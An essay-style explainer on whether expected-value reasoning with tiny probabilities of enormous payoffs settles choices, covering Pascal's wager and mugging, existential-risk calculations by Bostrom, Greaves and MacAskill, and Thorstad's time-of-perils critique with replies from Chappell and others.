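# Whether expected-value reasoning with tiny probabilities of huge payoffs settles which action is best

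## Expected value, existential risk and long-shot bets

Expected value measures how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain. It is the sum of the values of all the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A small chance of a large good can therefore equal or beat a large chance of a small one. This is rarely a problem in most choices, but it becomes controversial when the chance is tiny and the good enormous. Some philosophers and donors argue that work to prevent human extinction deserves priority over work against poverty or disease, even when it has only a tiny chance of making the difference, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. Whether expected value supports that conclusion, and how much it settles about what to do, is disputed in both decision theory (the study of rational choice) and ethics.

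### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose a health ministry can save 100 lives for certain, or spend the same money on a project that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1 million lives and otherwise achieves nothing. The sure option has an expected value of 100 lives. For the project the sum is

(1/1,000 × 1,000,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1,000 lives.

The project has ten times the expected value, although 999 times in 1,000 it saves nobody and 100 people die whom the ministry could have saved. If the chance of success falls to one in a million and the prize rises to 1 billion lives, the expected value is still 1,000 lives. For any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to give the project a higher expected value than saving 100 people for certain.

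The sure option is a safe bet, meaning an option very likely to do a moderate amount of good. A long shot is an option with a very small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. (At 1 in 1,000 the ministry's project is a rather generous example; the chances in the disputed cases are far smaller.)

An old argument for choosing by expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. A ministry that faced this choice 100,000 times and always took the project would succeed about 100 times and save about 100 million people, while the safe bet would save 10 million. But at odds of one in a trillion, even a million repetitions leave only about a one in a million chance of succeeding once, so the long-run argument is weakest in the cases people disagree about. The argument has also lost support among theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories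 of Rational Choice* (2022), as fewer of them took the numbers in such calculations to measure a real quantity.

Orthodox decision theory rests on something weaker, the maximisation of expected utility. The formula is the same, but the numbers that go into it come from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome and need not match the amount of good in it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic defence in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, then some utility function exists whose expectation those preferences maximise. The axioms require that she can compare any two gambles, that if she prefers A to B and B to C she prefers A to C, that some mixture of a better and a worse prize is exactly as good to her as a prize in between (continuity), and that mixing the same third prize into two gambles does not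 reverse her preference. They do not fix which utility function she has, and a great deal turns on that. Here is the ministry's choice on three different scales, where n is the number of lives saved:

| Utility of saving n lives | Sure 100 lives | 1 in 1,000 chance of 1 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 1,000 |
| square root of n | 10 | 1 |
| n / (n + 1,000) | about 0.091 | about 0.001 |

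On the square-root scale, the ministry is averse to risk and takes the safe bet. It would switch if the long shot could save more than 100 million lives, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth more than 10, the utility of saving 100 lives for sure. The last scale is bounded, and utility never exceeds 1. A 1 in 1,000 chance of any outcome is therefore worth at most 0.001, and no prize is large enough to make the ministry give up the sure 100 lives. A bound can thus rule out a long shot whatever the prize, whereas risk aversion alone only increases the prize needed to justify it.

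So coherent preferences alone do not oblige anyone to take the long shot. That obligation depends on two further claims: that outcomes contain amounts of value independent of anyone's preferences, and that a rational agent should be neutral about risk to that value. The first claim is attractive when lives are at stake, since it would be odd to think that the millionth person rescued matters less than the first. Risk neutrality is harder to establish, because a ministry can refuse to gamble with lives without thinking any of them less important.

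### Existential risk and small shifts in probability

The most important long shots here concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines the term similarly and distinguishes such outcomes from disasters that humanity could survive. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe would also take away everything that would have come after it, which is why the payoffs in these calculations are so large.

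Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let V be the value that depends on avoiding existential catastrophe, counted in lives. Let d be an action's risk reduction, the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe compared with doing nothing; d is negative if the action raises that probability. Let b be the action's ordinary benefit, the good it does apart from its effect on existential risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the action is r, then doing nothing has an expected value of (1 − r)V. The action has an expected value of (1 − r + d)V + b, if one treats b as the same whether or not catastrophe comes. Subtract one from the other and what remains is

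dV + b.

The baseline risk r cancels, so a given risk reduction d is worth the same whether r is 1% or 50%. The baseline only limits how large d can be, since no action can remove more risk than there is.

If V is 10 billion lives, somewhat more than the number of people now alive, an action with a d of 1 in 10 million and no ordinary benefit is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, the same as the ministry's project. Defenders of existential-risk work usually assume a far larger V because they count future generations.

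An action with a d of 1 in 10 million can be a small reduction in a serious risk. If the risk of catastrophe this century is 10%, the action lowers it to 9.99999%, and humanity probably survives either way. Similarly, a voter can think that her candidate already has a fair chance of winning and that her vote raises that chance very slightly. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good), draws this comparison between voting and existential-risk work. The entry also notes that the size of a probability depends on the description, since an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Small reductions can also add up. A million contributions, each with a d of 1 in 10 million, would remove the whole 10% if the last did as much as the first,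 though it almost certainly would not.

I think the sceptic can reply that this helps a donor decide whether to give less than the comparison with voting suggests, because the donor still gives up a certain good for a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. Anyone who finds that trade unreasonable when catastrophe is otherwise certain has no obvious reason to find it reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is 10%. The comparison does show that a danger need not be far-fetched just because d is tiny.

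### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The worry about tiny chances of huge rewards goes back to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who left among his notes an argument for believing in God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs it, Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that belief is the best bet. Let p be the probability that God exists. If he does, wagering for him brings salvation, which is infinitely good; every other outcome is finite. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

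(p × ∞) + (1 − p) × (some finite amount) = ∞,

whereas wagering against God has a finite expectation. It makes no difference whether p is one half or one in a trillion, so long as it is above zero.

That insensitivity to p is also the wager's weakness. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and if several gods offer infinite rewards, the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has infinite expected value. One can also reject infinite utilities because they violate the continuity axiom. The axiom requires some gamble between salvation and a finite evil to be exactly as good as an ordinary finite good, but any chance of salvation, however small, makes the gamble better. One may therefore dismiss the wager and keep the rest of decision theory.

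Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, countered that response in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large finite numbers. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

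Yudkowsky's difficulty was that a standard way of assigning probabilities does not make the mugger's threat improbable enough to ignore. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers from outside our world take a long program, so their probability is minute. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write down, and a mugger can increase the number of victims far faster than the length of the description. Yudkowsky also did not think that rival possibilities would cancel out the threat. Infinite rewards from competing gods are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel, but with finite stakes the tiny probabilities would have to balance exactly, and any small remainder would dominate everything else. He worried in particular about an AI that followed such a rule and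 lacked the human tendency to dismiss the mugger. He would not have paid the mugger himself, and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality, but he could not satisfactorily explain why.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal ten times the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. He puts the chance that the man will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, and the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal makes the good point that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks for the probability that he has them and will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. He can no longer use his earlier defence,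 because this single probability covers every promise the mugger might make. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which have an expected value of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 days.

Bostrom's mugger says that his powers are finite. With finite payoffs, the probability matters again. At one in 10 quadrillion, an offer of 10 quadrillion days only breaks even, and a victim who lowered the probability as fast as the mugger raised the promise would never have to pay. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a principle with this effect, which is summarised on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality. Only one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N others who have no such power over him, so the probability of being that person should shrink roughly in proportion to N. The mugger then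 gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But the principle is a problem for anyone who gives to reduce existential risk, because it seems to count equally against the claim that people alive today can decide the fate of an astronomically large future population.

A gamble can have infinite expected value even if every prize is finite. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value, so the total has no limit. If the units are utility, a bounded utility function removes the problem. It would also have stopped Bostrom's Pascal from handing over his wallet, but he says that his utility has no bound and that he rejects risk aversion.

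The magic in Pascal's mugging makes it easy to laugh at. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) moves the scene to a pub, where the mugger wants a pint. Instead of magic, he relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Three questions about a long shot

People who argue about cases like these often fail to separate three questions: whether a long shot can be better than a safe bet, which long shot is best, and whether the estimates can be trusted. Suppose a donor can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, and preventing the catastrophe would save 10 billion lives. The second option saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and whether that is better than saving 100 for certain is a question for decision theory. The most sweeping way to answer yes is fanaticism,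 the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the possible payoff is large enough.

A donor willing to back the long shot may still have to choose between, say, an asteroid survey and a pandemic laboratory. Both protect the same V, so she cannot use its size to work out which lowers the risk more.

The figure of 1 in 10 million may also be wrong. If the true risk reduction is 1 in 10 billion, the long shot is worth a single life and the safe bet is easily better. If the project makes catastrophe more likely, its effect on the risk has negative value. Even someone with no qualms about tiny probabilities has to face this possibility. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The two then try to work out how far that would help him avoid the next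 mugger.

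## The argument that a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs other goods

The stakes argument combines the formula dV + b with the claim that V is enormous. If V is large enough, dV exceeds the benefit of any ordinary charity even when d is minute. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The future could hold a vast amount of value, mainly because it could hold a vast number of lives.
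2. That value counts fully, so a good life a million years from now matters as much as a good life today.
3. Humanity will realise this value only if it avoids existential catastrophe.
4. Some available action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by d.
5. Of two options, the one with the higher expected value is better.

The action is therefore better than any alternative that does not change the risk and has an ordinary benefit below dV. But the premises put no lower limit on d, so they do not show that every reduction outweighs other goods. An action whose only benefit is reducing the risk beats a charity with benefit b only if d is greater than b/V. If V is 10^16 lives and the charity saves 100 people, d must be greater than 1 in 10^14.

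In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. They add that most of what is at stake lies more than 100 or even 1,000 years ahead, so the argument depends heavily on whether such distant lives count fully.

### From Parfit's war to strong longtermism

The argument grew out of a comparison near the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) put numbers to this. If 10 billion people live on Earth throughout the next billion years, the future contains 10^19 years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people,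 followed by a recovery within a thousand years, would eliminate just under 8,000 billion of those years. Extinction would eliminate more than 9 × 10^18, over a million times as many.

Bostrom extended the thought to other galaxies in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued from total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains in total. On that view every year's delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible lives, which looks like a reason to hurry. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom reckoned that a reduction in risk of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. (One per cent of a billion years is 10 million.)

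His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which also recommends a rule of thumb called Maxipok, contains the calculation that people quote most often. Bostrom's lowest estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. It assumes that Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years and that each of them lives for about a century:

10^9 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^16 lives.

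One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8. Reducing existential risk by that amount is therefore worth

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives.

Bostrom described the result as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives, which is correct. But he made an arithmetic error when he used his largest estimate, 10^52 lives. He gave that estimate a 1% chance of being right and valued a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The product of 10^52, 10^-2 and 10^-20 is 10^30, so his answer was 10 billion times too low. The error doesn't weaken his argument, but it is hard to spot because people have little intuition for numbers this large.

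Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, developed the argument into a thesis about how a society should spend its money. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. More exactly, they claim that in these decisions every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. They set the start of the far future surprisingly late, for example 100 years from now. To defend the claim, they compare the most good that money can do in each period. Their near-future benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then need an option that has a many times larger expected benefit to the far future and does no net harm before then.

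Their estimates of the size of the future vary enormously with the assumptions made about space and digital minds. The table lists some of the scenarios they take from earlier work by Newberry. For each scenario, it gives the risk reduction that would be worth as much as saving 100 lives for certain if that scenario were all that was at stake.

| Scenario | Future lives | Risk reduction worth 100 lives |
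|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^14 | 1 in 10^12 |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10^18 | 1 in 10^16 |
| Solar System, without digital life | 10^27 | 1 in 10^25 |
| Milky Way, without digital life | 10^36 | 1 in 10^34 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^45 | 1 in 10^43 |

The larger scenarios can dominate the expected number of future people even if they are unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 to it. How the remaining probability is divided among smaller futures then hardly matters. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reports its conclusion that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10^24.

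Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. If the effect is proportional to the money, $100 reduces the risk by 1 in 10^12. With 10^14 lives at stake, that saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as $100 spent on bednets. With 10^24 lives at stake, it saves a trillion lives in expectation.

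The result depends heavily on counting future people. On the same figures, if only the 8 billion or so people now alive counted, $100 would save 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what it would save if spent on bednets. The two options break even when V is 25 billion lives. Someone who thinks it is no loss if happy people never exist could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still buy bednets. So could someone who discounts future lives by 1% a year, because a population of 10 billion per century then has a discounted total of only about 10 billion lives, however long it lasts. Greaves and MacAskill start the calculation from total utilitarianism, but they do not reject either position merely by assumption, since they argue separately that the case survives various changes to that theory.

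The 1 in 100,000 figure is also much harder to check than the cost of saving a life with bednets. Charity evaluators can measure how many nets people use and how many children die of malaria, but nobody can count the existential catastrophes that a billion dollars has averted.

Pettigrew gives a simpler example in which the comparison is closer. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, each of whom will live for another 70 years, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is

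0.9 × 10 × 70 = 630 years of life.

The same sum given to an imaginary Longtermism Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million billion, or 10^-15. Survival is worth at least 9 × 10^18 years of life, so the expected benefit is at least

10^-15 × 9 × 10^18 = 9,000 years of life.

The fund comes out about 14 times better. Pettigrew stipulates the risk reduction of 10^-15. The two donations would tie at 7 × 10^-17, so the malaria charity would be the better choice if the stipulated figure were 15 times too high, which is a small error for a number so close to zero. Pettigrew presents the example to challenge its reasoning. He thinks that the correct decision theory takes account of attitudes to risk and that a risk-averse agent may have reason to hasten extinction.

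### If the danger never goes away

All these calculations count the value of the whole future as the benefit of averting one catastrophe. But humanity also has to survive every later catastrophe for that future to happen. Even a very small risk becomes serious over a long enough period. If the risk of extinction is 0.001% per thousand years, the chance of surviving for a billion years is about 0.0045%.

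Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, showed what continuing danger does to the stakes argument. He started from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value v and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it. The expected value of the future is then

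v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if r is 20%, but 999 times as much if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, so the risk reduction d is fr. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything that may follow, which together make v/r. That is V in this model. The action is therefore worth

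dV = fr × v/r = fv.

The value of reducing risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. At 2%, the action removes a tenth as much risk but protects a future ten times as long. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

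This is consistent with the earlier result that a given d is worth the same at any level of risk, because that result held V fixed. In Thorstad's model, a higher risk in every century makes V smaller. A fixed d is worth dv/r, so someone who puts the risk at 20% per century should value it a hundredth as much as someone who puts the risk at 0.2%. People who want to win support for reducing existential risk usually stress how high it is. Thorstad remarks on an Oxford ethics blog that many of them may have been supporting their opponents' position.

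In the model, if a century contains 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, V falls to 50 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending on artificial intelligence then becomes 0.05 lives per $100, which is still twice as good as bednets. That advantage is no longer astronomical, and a modest error in any of the figures could reverse the ranking. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but says he has not found good reason to think it astronomically valuable.

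His later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, tests whether more generous assumptions restore the advantage of reducing risk over other goods. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of the present century and r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20%, a cut of one tenth is then worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, or 49,950 times as much if the risk is only 0.2%. Growth therefore greatly strengthens the argument, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

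Permanent safety measures do not help the pessimist much either. Suppose an action permanently lowers the risk per century by one tenth, from 20% to 18%. The benefit is five ninths of a century's value. A permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, which is a lot by ordinary standards but far less than the millions of centuries in Bostrom's calculation.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the present danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, suggested that civilisations go through a time of perils after they acquire the technology to destroy themselves, and that those that survive it may become safe. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level s. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Humanity must still get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries,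 which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). After that the future is worth v(1 − s)/s. The benefit that comes from reaching safety is therefore

fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

There is also a benefit during the dangerous period, but it is never more than fv. With r at 20% and f at one tenth, *High risk, low reward* gives the following totals:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
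|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's prose has 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16, as his table does.)

The argument therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. An analogy in the paper shows why the dangerous period must be short. If you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, you should do a great deal to survive until Monday. But if the same daily risk lasts for the coming year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, and you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

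Bostrom's lowest estimate, 10^16 lives, assumes a population of one billion lasting 10 million centuries. For the expected future to be that long, existential risk must fall to about 1 in 10 million per century, which is far lower than any risk in the table.

Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall in existential risk. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, yet future technology is likely to be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if a country of that size came to care about everyone, its reason to reduce existential risk would become at most twenty times stronger. That may be a large improvement, but the hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a factor of thousands or more.

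Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, further consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from producing consumer goods to producing safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk then falls towards zero under certain conditions. But the model treats consumption as the source of the risk. Thorstad objects that the risks pessimists fear most, such as engineered diseases and rogue artificial intelligence, come from technology, so the proof may not apply to them.

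Thorstad sets aside one important argument, that an advanced artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by bringing civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. He mentions it in a footnote and says that it raises too many questions to settle in a paper. Since many defenders of the stakes argument rely on a development like this, his case against a lasting fall in risk has a large gap.

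### A small chance of a huge future

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even if the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", as Thorstad wrote in 2022, it may not follow that V is modest. Someone could be 99% confident in a model that implies low stakes and give the remaining 1% to a model with stakes so high that they dominate the expectation. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely.

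We can check the objection with Thorstad's own formula. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16,000 centuries. If this scenario has only a 1% chance of being true, and the simple model, in which the risk stays at 20% per century forever, has a 99% chance, the cut is still worth about 160 centuries in expectation. That is 1,600 times its value in the simple model, where fv is a tenth of a century. Chappell suspects that longtermists disagree so widely about the value of their best projects partly because some of them report the result of their favourite model when they should average over all the models they find credible.

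Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, took the same reply much further. The post gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10^48. A risk reduction of 1 in 10^20 then creates 10^28 extra lives in expectation. The blogger allows only a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and only a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would escape the others for long enough. That still leaves 10^26 lives, far more than any bednet programme could save. To bring the total down to an ordinary size, a critic would have to hold that the probability of a future shrinks in proportion to its value. The blogger thinks that any doubt about this would make the expectation enormous again.

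Hanson's reply to Pascal's mugger has that proportional effect, so the position is not absurd. Arepo, a commenter on the same post, observes that expected payoffs in real life often fall as the promised reward grows, and sees no reason why astronomical rewards should be exempt. Another commenter, mhendric, thinks the reply may succeed but changes what donors are asked to believe. In addition to the original premises of dangerous technology and a large future, they would have to accept that a technology can reduce every other risk almost to nothing, and mhendric expects many funders to find this version much less attractive.

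Thorstad (2025) calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He says he had argued that certain claims about the future were implausible to begin with and had little evidence behind them, and that his critics then assigned those claims a probability large enough for their purposes without supplying more evidence.

His first objection is that anyone can invent a scenario with immense stakes. He imagines a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The stakes give nobody a reason to assign this story a 1% chance, and he would put it below 1 in 10^100. The time of perils is a far more serious idea, but the version that supports the largest estimates makes four claims at once: that the risk is now about 10–20% per century, that it will fall sharply within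 a few centuries, that it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. If a reader gives each claim a 30% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8%. At 3% each, it is about one in a million, though there is little evidence for either figure.

Thorstad also argues that using the reply repeatedly weakens the case for longtermism. If a longtermist answers doubts about the time of perils by settling for a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true, the value of the project falls by a factor of 100. Doubts about population size may reduce it by another factor of 100, and so may doubts about decision theory or about duties to people now alive. Thorstad therefore tries to defeat longtermism by combining many separate objections, none of which needs to be fatal by itself.

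Whether this works depends on how many zeros there are. Take again the estimate that $100 buys a risk reduction of 1 in 10^12. If V is 10^16 lives, that is worth 10,000 lives, and three discounts to 1% reduce it to 0.01 lives, below the 0.025 that bednets save. If V is 10^24, it takes seven such discounts. With 10^52 it takes 21. Thorstad doubts that longtermists can make the move a dozen times, but someone who really accepts the largest figure can afford to. Against such a person he needs credences far below 1%, and for those he has to argue that the hypotheses are extremely improbable, which is more than saying that their defenders have not proved them. (An expected population of 10^24 may also include some of these discounts already, and nobody should apply them twice.)

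Chappell replied in the comments under the post that he had been explaining how expected value works and had offered the 1% only as an illustration for readers who shared something like his own view. He said that Thorstad's paper had treated the case for the time of perils as inconclusive, which was not enough to refute longtermism. He also rejected the comparison with the carols because he finds them nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. In a separate exchange, Chappell says that he deals with Pascal's mugger much as the sceptics deal with existential risk, by assigning lower probabilities as the promised stakes grow. But he finds astronomical stakes much more credible when the subject is human survival, and he has little more to say to someone who does not.

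Chappell is right about the logic, since someone can conclude that a claim is "probably false" and still give it enough credence to make the expected stakes enormous. But Thorstad is also right that someone has to defend that credence. A donor who lowers her credence from one in a hundred to one in a billion cuts the expected benefit by a factor of 10 million, and she cannot work out which figure to use from the size of the stakes.

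### Which futures become more likely

A sceptic may accept that the expected value of the future is vast but doubt that averting extinction makes the best futures much more likely. Most of that expected value comes from a few astronomically good futures. An action that reduces the risk of extinction this century makes the worst futures less likely, but it might mainly raise the probability of futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a century later.

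Suppose there are only three possible futures. In the first, humanity dies out this century and there are no further lives. In the second, it dies out next century, after 10 billion more lives. In the third, it survives long enough for 10^16 more lives. An action lowers the probability of extinction this century by one in a million. The action is worth 10,000 lives in expectation if all of that probability goes to the second future, and 10 billion if it all goes to the third. The usual calculation assumes something close to the higher figure.

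It should be easier to delay an early extinction slightly than to replace it with a billion years of flourishing. One reason to expect this is an analogy with ordinary charitable work, whose measurable effects seem to fade within decades or centuries. An advocate who claims that the longer future is just as easy to secure needs evidence of a lasting effect.

The natural objection is that humanity must survive this century to reach any later one. A person who plays Russian roulette likewise risks all the years she might have lived, although pulling the trigger takes only a moment. The probability of reaching the far future is the probability of surviving this century multiplied by the probability of surviving each later century, given survival up to that point. An action that raises the first probability and leaves the others unchanged raises the whole product in the same proportion. The benefit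 would vanish only if the later probabilities fell enough to offset the gain, and it would be strange if averting a disaster in this century made humanity that much more likely to perish in the next. If anything, people who have learned to prevent one catastrophe should be better at preventing another.

Extinction removes every later year at once, so the fading effects of ordinary charity, such as giving bednets, are a poor guide to the value of preventing it. But this objection assumes that a long future is reasonably likely if humanity survives the century. If that chance is 50%, the action in the example is worth about 5 billion lives. If it is one in a million, the action is worth about 20,000, because in nearly every case where it prevents extinction, humanity dies out a century later. A sceptic can therefore accept the multiplication but deny that a long future is likely enough to make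 V astronomical, as Thorstad does.

An advocate might answer that existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so an action that lowers existential risk overall must make a long and valuable future more likely. That is true, but the uncertainty is then about d. A pandemic programme may clearly lower the chance that everyone dies before 2050. Its supporters can count that whole reduction as a reduction in existential risk only if they also have reason to believe that another existential catastrophe would not soon befall the people it saves.

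## What large stakes leave undecided

A donor who accepts every premise of the stakes argument still has to choose between particular actions. Take two that cost the same, A and B, and mark each action's risk reduction and ordinary benefit with its letter. Compared with doing nothing, A has an expected value of d_A V + b_A and B has an expected value of d_B V + b_B. A is therefore better than B exactly when

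(d_A − d_B)V > b_B − b_A.

On the left is the number of lives by which A's effect on existential risk beats B's. On the right is the number of lives by which B's ordinary benefit beats A's. If A reduces the risk more, dividing both sides by d_A − d_B gives

V > (b_B − b_A)/(d_A − d_B),

so A wins as soon as V passes that level and keeps winning at every higher V. If B reduces the risk more, B wins once V is large enough. If the two reduce it equally, V drops out and ordinary benefit decides.

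For a large enough V, then, the ranking depends only on which action has the larger d. The size of V gives no help with that question. People estimate V from how long humanity might last and how many people could be alive at once, and neither fact concerns any programme that a donor could fund. (The inequality assumes that both actions protect the same future. An action might also change how good that future is, which would need another term.)

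### Two projects and a safe bet

Suppose that an asteroid survey lowers existential risk by 1 × 10^-8 and a pandemic laboratory lowers it by 3 × 10^-8 for the same money, and that neither has any ordinary benefit. Their expected values in lives are:

| V | Asteroid survey | Pandemic laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^8 | 3 × 10^8 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 |
| 10^52 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^44 | 3 |

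The laboratory is three times as good as the survey in every row. If someone had mixed up the two risk reductions, correcting the mistake would make the survey three times as good instead, without changing V. The expected loss from choosing wrongly grows with V. Funding the survey instead of the laboratory loses 200 million lives in expectation if V is 10^16, and 2 × 10^44 if V is 10^52. Larger losses are a good reason to spend more on finding out which project is better, but they are not evidence for either one.

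The size of V can matter when ordinary benefits differ. Suppose the survey also saves a million lives by giving warning of smaller impacts. The two projects then tie when V is 10^6 / (2 × 10^-8), or 5 × 10^13 lives. The survey is better at the 50 billion lives that Thorstad's pessimistic model allows, and the laboratory is better at Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10^16, so this donor's choice depends on which figure she accepts. Once she accepts 10^16, raising the estimate to 10^52 doesn't change which project is better.

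As before, a project must have a d above b/V to beat a safe bet that saves 1,000 lives and has no effect on the risk. That threshold is 10^-13, or one in 10 trillion, when V is 10^16, and 10^-49 when V is 10^52. The survey and the laboratory both have a d well above the higher threshold.

The stakes argument does settle that threshold once a donor has estimated V. It also implies that donors should compare options by their effects on existential risk. For someone who puts V at 10^16, a difference in d of more than 10^-13 between two options outweighs an ordinary benefit of 1,000 lives, even if both options are malaria charities.

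But a low threshold does not mean that any given project exceeds it. A project with no effect on the risk falls short however large V is, and one that raises the risk does worse as V grows. Many projects might exceed the threshold, and knowing that they do is not enough to determine which is best.

### The safe bet also affects the risk

The comparison with the safe bet assumed that saving 1,000 lives does not change existential risk. With V at 10^16, this is a strong assumption, because an indirect effect with a d of 10^-13, or one in 10 trillion, matters as much as the 1,000 lives the charity saves directly. The people it saves will work, vote and bring up children, and a few may go into science or government. The charity also trains staff and changes what its donors care about.

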